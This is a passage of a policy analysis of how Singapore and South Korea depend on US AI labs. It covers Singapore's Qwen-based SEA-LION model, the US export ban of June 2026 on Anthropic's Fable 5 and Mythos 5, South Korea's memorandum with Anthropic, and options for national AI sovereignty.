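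Officials who use several labs' models can compare them, for example on how well they handle Tamil, and can check one company's account of a new risk against another's. They may not be able to tell the public what they find. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought control over what reviewers of their models may publish.

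Singapore has a financial stake in Anthropic, one of the four companies. GIC, the fund that invests the country's reserves, first invested in September 2025 and led Anthropic's US$30 billion funding round in February 2026. GIC doesn't choose software for ministries, and nothing suggests that its stake has influenced a purchase. But because Singapore profits if Anthropic does well, its ministries have more reason than most to publish how they choose between suppliers.

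The main weakness is that all four companies answer to the US government. Working with several labs protects Singapore if one fails or becomes too expensive, but a US order could cut off several at once, and this risk has been more than theoretical since June 2026. Singapore has some non-US options outside the four memoranda. HTX, which develops technology for the police and other security services, signed a contract with the French company Mistral AI as well as Microsoft, according to Microsoft (2025). One version of SEA-LION also builds on Apertus, a Swiss model.

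Shared cloud services create a second kind of dependence. An agency that buys OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Microsoft's cloud still relies on one contract, one login system and one company that can suspend its account. Google Cloud is due to host A*STAR's tools and the university's sandbox, and AI Singapore trained a version of SEA-LION there. Signing more memoranda does not reduce this dependence. To do that, agencies would have to keep copies of important data elsewhere and occasionally rehearse a move to another provider, which takes work and costs money.

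### Qwen as the base of a national model

SEA-LION is part of a S$70 million national programme. In *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025*, Tan (2025), a senior minister of state, called it one of the country's two national language models and said it was not a frontier model. It is still the best test of whether Singapore favours American AI, because the state chose what to build it on.

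In November 2025, TechNode's *Singapore's national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) reported that AI Singapore had moved SEA-LION from Meta's models to Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Alibaba provided technical support and said the model had been trained on an extra 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text. AI Singapore contributed regional data and tested the model. AI Singapore and Alibaba had first been competitors. Alibaba's SeaLLM and the first SEA-LION came out within days of each other in December 2023, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025).

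The switch was less complete than the headline implied. AI Singapore also released the Gemma 3 version in late 2025, and Thian lists Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Apertus as the family's base models. The next release, version 4.5, came out on 20 May 2026, the day of the Google and OpenAI announcements. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, wrote that this version used Qwen 3.6 and the small Gemma 4 E2B.

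AI Singapore built the Qwen version of 4.5 using two Chinese models, both made by Alibaba. It started with a 27-billion-parameter model and improved it by distillation, training it to reproduce the output of a 397-billion-parameter model. The National Research Foundation paid for the work and IMDA supported it. Both bodies are also partners of Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

AI Singapore seems to have chosen Alibaba's Qwen for its quality. The first Qwen version ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters on SEA-HELM, a set of tests for the region's languages, while the Gemma 3 version came fourth of 55 models. AI Singapore helps run those tests, so it was partly evaluating its own work, but it had no obvious reason to favour Alibaba's version over Google's. The American labs don't appear to have objected to the choice, since Google and OpenAI went ahead with their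 agreements on the day of the new release.

AI Singapore's use of Qwen is decent evidence that Singapore will use Chinese technology when it is better. It is weaker evidence of neutrality between China and the United States, because using Qwen carries so little political risk. AI Singapore downloaded the weights and can keep them. Alibaba can't switch the model off or read what people type into it, though it could stop publishing new versions. By contrast, Singapore relies on American companies for day-to-day services, engineers, offices and the strongest models. Alibaba has no agreement with the ministry comparable to OpenAI's.

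A downloaded model can still reflect its developer's politics. Chinese developers have to follow their government's rules on sensitive subjects, and several Southeast Asian countries dispute China's claims in the South China Sea. AI Singapore's description of version 4.5 lists tests of translation, reasoning, toxicity and cultural knowledge, but none of political slant. AI Singapore also warns that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and leaves that to whoever uses it. In Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore makes AI more inclusive for Southeast Asia with Gemma 2*, AI Singapore complained that existing models reflected the worldviews of the American West Coast and China. Building on both Qwen and Gemma helps a little, because AI Singapore can compare a Chinese model with an American one.

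Singapore would face a harder test if Washington objected to Chinese companies' other business there. Constantin reports that OpenAI and Google were selling advanced AI to Singapore-registered arms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, whose parent companies are on a Pentagon list. Anthropic refuses to sell its frontier models to Chinese-owned companies wherever they are, and has pressed for broader American controls. Singapore itself faces no restriction, which is part of its appeal to both sides. If the United States made Singapore's access to American AI depend on shutting those companies out, the government would have to choose between its American suppliers and its Chinese investors, and having four memoranda instead of one would not help much.

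## The US export ban of June 2026 and South Korea's agreement with Anthropic

The US order that Kenneth Tiong raised in Singapore's parliament cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026. Less than two weeks earlier, South Korea had gained access to Anthropic's best model for finding security flaws. It signed a memorandum with the company while the ban was still in force.

### How South Korea got in and was shut out

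In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, whose members use its restricted Mythos models to check their own systems before attackers do. The Korea Times (2026) put the first group at about 50 organisations. South Korea's science ministry wanted to join. In May an official told DigitalToday that work on a memorandum with Anthropic would progress once the company opened its Seoul office, probably in June. Meanwhile the ministry was relying on simulated attacks with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model, and some Korean companies had joined a similar programme at OpenAI.

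South Korean organisations joined Glasswing before the memorandum. On 2 June Anthropic opened Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, and a day later the ministry confirmed to Reuters that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles cyberattacks, had access to Mythos. Samsung Electronics, the chipmaker SK hynix and the mobile carrier SK Telecom also joined. SK Telecom announced its access on 4 June and said it was the first mobile carrier in Asia to get it, according to Why Times.

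SK Telecom lost that access within days. The White House asked Anthropic to revoke it over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied immediately, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, which drew on reporting by Wired.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, the company received a US government order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national. The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it for hacking.

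The order was an export control, a government rule that bans supplying a technology to foreigners or requires a license to do so. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig called it the first known American use of such powers against a particular frontier model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

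There are two accounts of what led to the order. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cited a Washington Post report that the administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and that Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more but took several days to name them. One was a Korean telecom company that officials suspected of links to China. Tom's Hardware treats that dispute as separate and traces the order to a report by Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, on Fable 5's safeguards.

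The Amazon account fits better with how the ban ended, because the known terms covered safeguards and testing and didn't mention foreign partners. The quarrel over the list could still explain why officials were unwilling to accept Anthropic's assurances. Anthropic argued that weaker models could do everything described in the Amazon report, and about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the controls.

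### What came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to negotiate. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a first group of American users. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put that group at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. On 30 June, after 18 days, the government lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the right to reimpose them if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its promises.

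Korean users of Fable 5 regained access on 1 July, along with everyone else. It is less certain whether Korean organisations regained access to Mythos 5. On 30 June, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said the company was still talking to the government about its foreign Glasswing partners. A one-line update the next day announced that access to both models was restored, but did not name any country or member. Kim Ju-eun (2026) reported in HuffPost Korea the same day that KISA, Samsung, SK hynix and SK Telecom would regain access, but none of the four seems to have confirmed it publicly. SK Telecom's access is the most doubtful because it ended before the ban, at the White House's separate request, so lifting the ban did not automatically restore it.

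The interruption probably did little damage. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Export Controls on Mythos Impact Korea's Project Glasswing Participation*, the Korean members had joined so recently that they weren't yet actively using the model. A ban in 2027, after a year of building Mythos into the defences of banks and power companies, would have done much more damage.

### The memorandum signed during the ban

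South Korea's science ministry and Anthropic signed their memorandum on 17 or 18 June. *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem* (Nam, 2026) dates the office's opening to Wednesday 17 June. DigitalToday reports that the signing took place the day after the opening, which would be 18 June, but also that it took place on a Wednesday, which would be 17 June. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already discussed cooperation with Dario Amodei at an AI summit in India in February, so the memorandum wasn't a response to the ban.

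Neither side seems to have published the text. By the ministry's account, it covers work in three areas.

- Safety in Korean. South Korea's AI safety institute and Anthropic will test how models behave in Korean, and how people might misuse them. A tester could put the same 200 dangerous requests to Claude in English and in Korean. If it refused 198 in English but only 180 in Korean, Anthropic would know that its safeguards had a gap.
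- Agents. The two will also evaluate AI agents that act on their own, partly by red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.
- Cybersecurity. They will look for AI vulnerabilities, including in finance, and share expertise and information about threats.

Anthropic (2026) describes the purpose more broadly as the safe and responsible adoption of AI across the public sector. In the same announcement, it promised Claude access for up to 60 researchers at a consortium of four Korean universities. That offer is separate from the memorandum, and nothing suggests that the ministry can hold Anthropic to it.

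This agreement is narrower and more practical than the ministry's agreement with Google DeepMind. Anthropic needs the Korean institute's knowledge of the language and the local banks, and the institute needs Anthropic's knowledge of the model. The data is mostly test results and threat reports, and neither account mentions public records or scientific datasets.

Neither account mentions a promise of continued access, and such a promise would have given Seoul little protection. Anthropic is an American company and must obey lawful American orders. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding, but the company complied the same day. The Korean ministry has no say in American export law. Even a binding contract would normally excuse a supplier whose government forbids it to deliver, so Seoul might at best have got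 a refund.

Anthropic could promise to argue for its Korean partners in Washington or to warn them of trouble, but the US Commerce Department decided the matter. According to ZDNet Korea, Anthropic executives told reporters at the opening of the Seoul office that the problem would soon be solved, and they were right.

Washington also got firmer promises out of Anthropic in June than Seoul did.

| Subject | South Korea, memorandum | United States, commitments of 30 June |
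| --- | --- | --- |
| Testing | Joint safety tests in Korean, evaluation of agents | Expanded early access to major new models and their safeguards before release |
| Threats | Exchange of information on cyber threats | Prompt notice of serious misuse, threat reports before publication |
| Resources | None announced in the memorandum | Dedicated Anthropic teams and a significant share of computing power |
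| If Anthropic falls short | No known remedy | Commerce Department may reimpose the ban |

Anthropic's commitments to the US government are also voluntary, at least in form. They differ in that South Korea's access now depends partly on whether Anthropic keeps them, as the last row of the table shows.

### Three different risks

"Losing access" can mean several things, and a precaution against one may be useless against another.

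A lab may withdraw for its own reasons. It might raise its prices, retire a model that a ministry relies on, or give scarce computing power to customers who pay more. A second supplier helps a great deal, as does a contract with a long notice period. In a small example of this risk in June, Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but it switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't tell them apart from its other customers.

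A contract with a lab cannot stop the lab's government from banning exports of its models, and a second American supplier helps only if the ban doesn't cover it. The June order named two models, both from Anthropic, and Japan's government began talking more to OpenAI and Google, according to a Nikkei report relayed by The Asia Business Daily. But that month OpenAI limited its own new model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at the US government's request, so a country that switched from Anthropic to OpenAI for the newest model might also have had restricted access there.

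A partner may also come under suspicion of ties to a rival power. SK Telecom lost its access before the general ban, while KISA and Samsung kept theirs until then. The public evidence against SK Telecom is thin. Tom's Hardware found that the company earned about $1.9 million in China in 2024 and employed seven people there. It sold its stake of about 6.6% in the state-owned carrier China Unicom in 2009, but still has a small share in an old joint venture. The American concern is reportedly about its parent, SK Group, which has large interests in China. But SK hynix belongs to the same group, and there is no report that the White House objected to it. SK Telecom denies any ties to China and says the claims lack verified facts.

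This last risk is the hardest to guard against, because nobody has published the standard that SK Telecom failed to meet. Adding suppliers doesn't help if they all follow the same government's advice. It would help if Washington published its criteria, vetted foreign members before they joined, and gave them a way to answer the charge. The Korean government could ask for that without taking a position on whether the suspicion was fair. Anthropic could clear names with the administration before it grants access, which it seems not to have done properly with the last 50.

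### Four partners and a home-grown model

According to the ministry, South Korea now cooperates with four global AI companies: Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI's October 2025 memorandum with the ministry was mainly about possible data centres outside the Seoul region. Nvidia matters most as a chip supplier, so South Korea has three frontier labs to choose from. But all its partners are American or American-owned, as Singapore's are.

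South Korea remained willing to use American models after the ban. On 3 September, its Financial Services Commission published *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026), which set out how more financial firms could test frontier models for cybersecurity. The rule keeps these firms' internal systems separate from outside networks. The regulator evidently thinks that banks are in more danger without the best models than if they use them and might lose access. It is probably right as long as firms are only testing the models.

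Korean companies are also trying to build their own. In August ZDNet Korea described a race for home-grown security AI under the name "K-Mythos".

In October Ryu Je-myung, a vice-minister of science, announced a far larger government plan to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) in a frontier model project that starts in 2027, as Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*. The aim is a model that can compete with the leading Chinese open models. About 3.9 trillion won would pay for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. That is about $290,000 a chip, so the sum presumably also covers the servers and much else around them. The other 800 billion won would pay for training data.

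The reason Ryu gave for South Korea's decision predates the June ban by two months. He said the government and the companies agreed that competition had entered a new phase when Anthropic previewed Mythos in April. The ministry does mention national security needs, and the ban can't have weakened the case in cabinet, but no official seems to have named the ban as the cause.

The state already runs a knockout competition for the best Korean model, which began in 2025. Three teams remain, and two will win by the end of 2026. Each winner was to get the use of 1,000 chips throughout 2027. Ryu said the competing companies had told the ministry that reaching the frontier would take pooled resources instead. So under the new project the state would take shares, perhaps in a new joint company, and private investors would have to match its money. The shares would also let the public profit if the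 model succeeds, which none of the memoranda with foreign labs seems to offer.

The sum for data is about $590 million, a sixth of the state's investment. Governments have been discussing access to data with foreign labs without naming a price. The ministry hasn't said whom it would pay. If some of the money goes to Korean publishers, hospitals or factories, they will have a price to cite the next time a foreign lab asks for similar data.

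Matching private money might double South Korea's 4.7 trillion won. That could be enough to build a model close to the best Chinese open ones, but it is very unlikely to be enough to replace Mythos. Five American companies are expected to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, about 200 times the 4.7 trillion won, though most of their spending isn't for training models.

### Can a country stay neutral?

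South Korea is both importing American models and building its own. The policy analyst Anton Leicht thinks most countries of its size should put nearly all their effort into importing. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that only the United States and China have the capital, energy and chips to keep up with the frontier, which is advancing faster every year. Leicht also argues that a national champion does harm because it fails slowly. Ministers who have funded one keep hearing that it is doing well, and they may push schools and offices to use a worse product to protect it.

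Leicht wants governments to negotiate long framework agreements with several labs, setting terms for the state's own use and guarantees for private companies. He also wants software that lets users swap one model for another, and data centres in several countries. These measures deal well with price rises and fairly well with suppliers who ration computing power. Leicht admits that nothing fully protects against a complete cut-off. He relies on the damage to the exporter's credibility as a deterrent, and on a weaker model from an ally as a fallback.

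The June ban counts against Leicht's argument about credibility. The US government cut off foreigners over a disputed safeguard in one product, not in a war or a trade crisis. Singapore still signed with Anthropic in October and Chile with OpenAI in November, so the ban can't have damaged American credibility very much. In Leicht's favour, the ban lasted less than three weeks, and customers with a second supplier could switch. His framework agreements would not have prevented the ban, but a good one might have required the lab to keep an older model running and help its customers switch to it.

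*Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, puts more weight on a country's own capacity. It agrees that no other country can match the two powers in every area, and recommends "modular sovereignty", which means keeping control of the most important layers and accepting dependence in the rest. A country might buy general chatbots abroad but insist on its own or an ally's systems in hospitals, power grids and ports, where it matters who can switch a system off. It would also keep its data and software portable, and have open models ready in case a foreign supplier closes.

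A Korean fallback would have worked tolerably in June, because most tasks don't need the best model. It would have been weakest at the task for which South Korea had joined Glasswing, which was defending against attackers who use a frontier model. Those defenders want a frontier model too, and a Korean one would have been well behind.

Brookings concedes that Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, will remain exposed to American law because it will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. South Korea's plan has the same problem with its 10,000 chips. But while the export ban stopped Mythos overnight, a ban on chips would stop only new deliveries. Chips already in a Korean data centre would keep working, at least for a while, and so would the models trained on them. That continued access seems to justify the spending even if the Korean model never reaches the frontier.

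Some countries hope to do better by staying neutral and taking offers from both powers. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that this can work if the powers treat AI like oil. They then compete for customers, and a country can deal with both, much as India has combined close business ties to the United States with tolerable relations with China. But if the powers treat AI as a weapon, they share it only with countries they trust, and all other countries have to align with one power.

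The best argument for balancing between the powers is that a country can keep a Chinese open model once it has downloaded it, as Singapore did with Qwen, whereas an American lab can switch its models off. Anthropic found in its own tests in June that Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open model, could do everything described in the report that had alarmed Washington. A Korean company with a copy of Kimi could have used it for routine work on 13 June. But few Korean officials would want a Chinese model used to search for security flaws in the country's power grid.

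In June, Washington appeared to treat AI much more like weapons than like oil. South Korea is a US military ally and had joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of chips, minerals and AI, but it still lost access on the same day as every other country. The SK Telecom case suggests that even modest links to China can be damaging. South Korea therefore has little to gain from balancing between the United States and China, at least in security work. A country that mostly wants cheap translation and tutoring software would risk much less by balancing.

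A fourth idea, which Brookings also supports, is for the middle powers to pool their resources. Japan would bring robotics, South Korea memory chips and competitive models, and Europe money and a large market. Members would share the cost of computing and training, and get access in proportion to their contributions. Governments would commit in advance to buy the results, as airlines did for the first Airbus planes. The main argument for pooling is size, since South Korea's $3.48 billion is small alone but would be a respectable share of a joint fund.

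Brookings acknowledges that the work would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, and that Japan and South Korea don't fully trust each other with technology. It also notes that Gaia-X, an earlier European attempt at shared cloud infrastructure, worked on standards for years without producing a real competitor to the American companies. Washington might also object. Reuters reported in August that the State Department had drafted a letter telling members of Pax Silica not to join "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It isn't known whether the department sent it.

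No such pool existed in June, and the first of the large European computing centres isn't due before about mid-2028, so pooling can't yet be judged by its results. The ban gave Glasswing's foreign members, in at least 15 countries, the same problem on the same day. A joint request from all their governments might have had some influence in Washington and would have taken almost no effort, but there is no sign that they made one. Japan looked for other suppliers, and the Korean ministry said it was checking the facts and discussing possible responses.

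Of these approaches, importing from several labs and keeping a modest fallback at home holds up best against the June export ban. It would have kept most Korean users working, and it doesn't depend on reaching the frontier or on 15 governments agreeing. South Korea has the imports, but its fallback is growing well beyond what either Leicht or Brookings would advise.

### Does shared data give a state any leverage?

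Governments sometimes treat their data as leverage. Data that a lab has already trained on, such as the Korean genomes in the earlier example, gives a government very little leverage after a cut-off, because deleting the files doesn't undo the training.

South Korea has more leverage over data it has not yet handed over. If Seoul released 20,000 genomes a year, and only while Korean researchers could use the resulting model, the lab would lose the remaining genomes by withdrawing. It would be better still to keep the files in South Korea and let the lab train on them there, under Korean control. Brookings recommends similar arrangements for factories, including federated learning. A contract can also require a payment if access ends for any reason, including a government order.

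All of this puts pressure on the lab, which in June was already trying to get the ban lifted. The US Commerce Department doesn't train models on Korean genomes, so it would lose nothing if South Korea withheld them. Data therefore gives South Korea some protection against a lab losing interest, but almost none against action by the US government.

South Korea's chips give it better leverage over Washington. American AI depends on memory from Samsung and SK hynix, and Nam (2026), *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*, reports that two days after the ban Koreans were calling for the country to use that position. Brookings advises against open threats, since South Korea needs American processors just as badly. It thinks this mutual dependence should restrain both sides without anyone mentioning it, though it did not restrain Washington on 12 June.

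As far as is known, no Korean public dataset had gone to Anthropic by June, so the ban didn't test any of this. But Anthropic does keep some data after access ends. According to CMOtech Asia, it stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days to detect attacks, and says it won't train on it. If KISA used Mythos to check a Korean power company's software, Anthropic would hold a record of the code and its weaknesses for a month, even if KISA lost access the next morning. Such records give South Korea no bargaining power, and they are a good reason to agree in writing, before the first scan, on who may see them.
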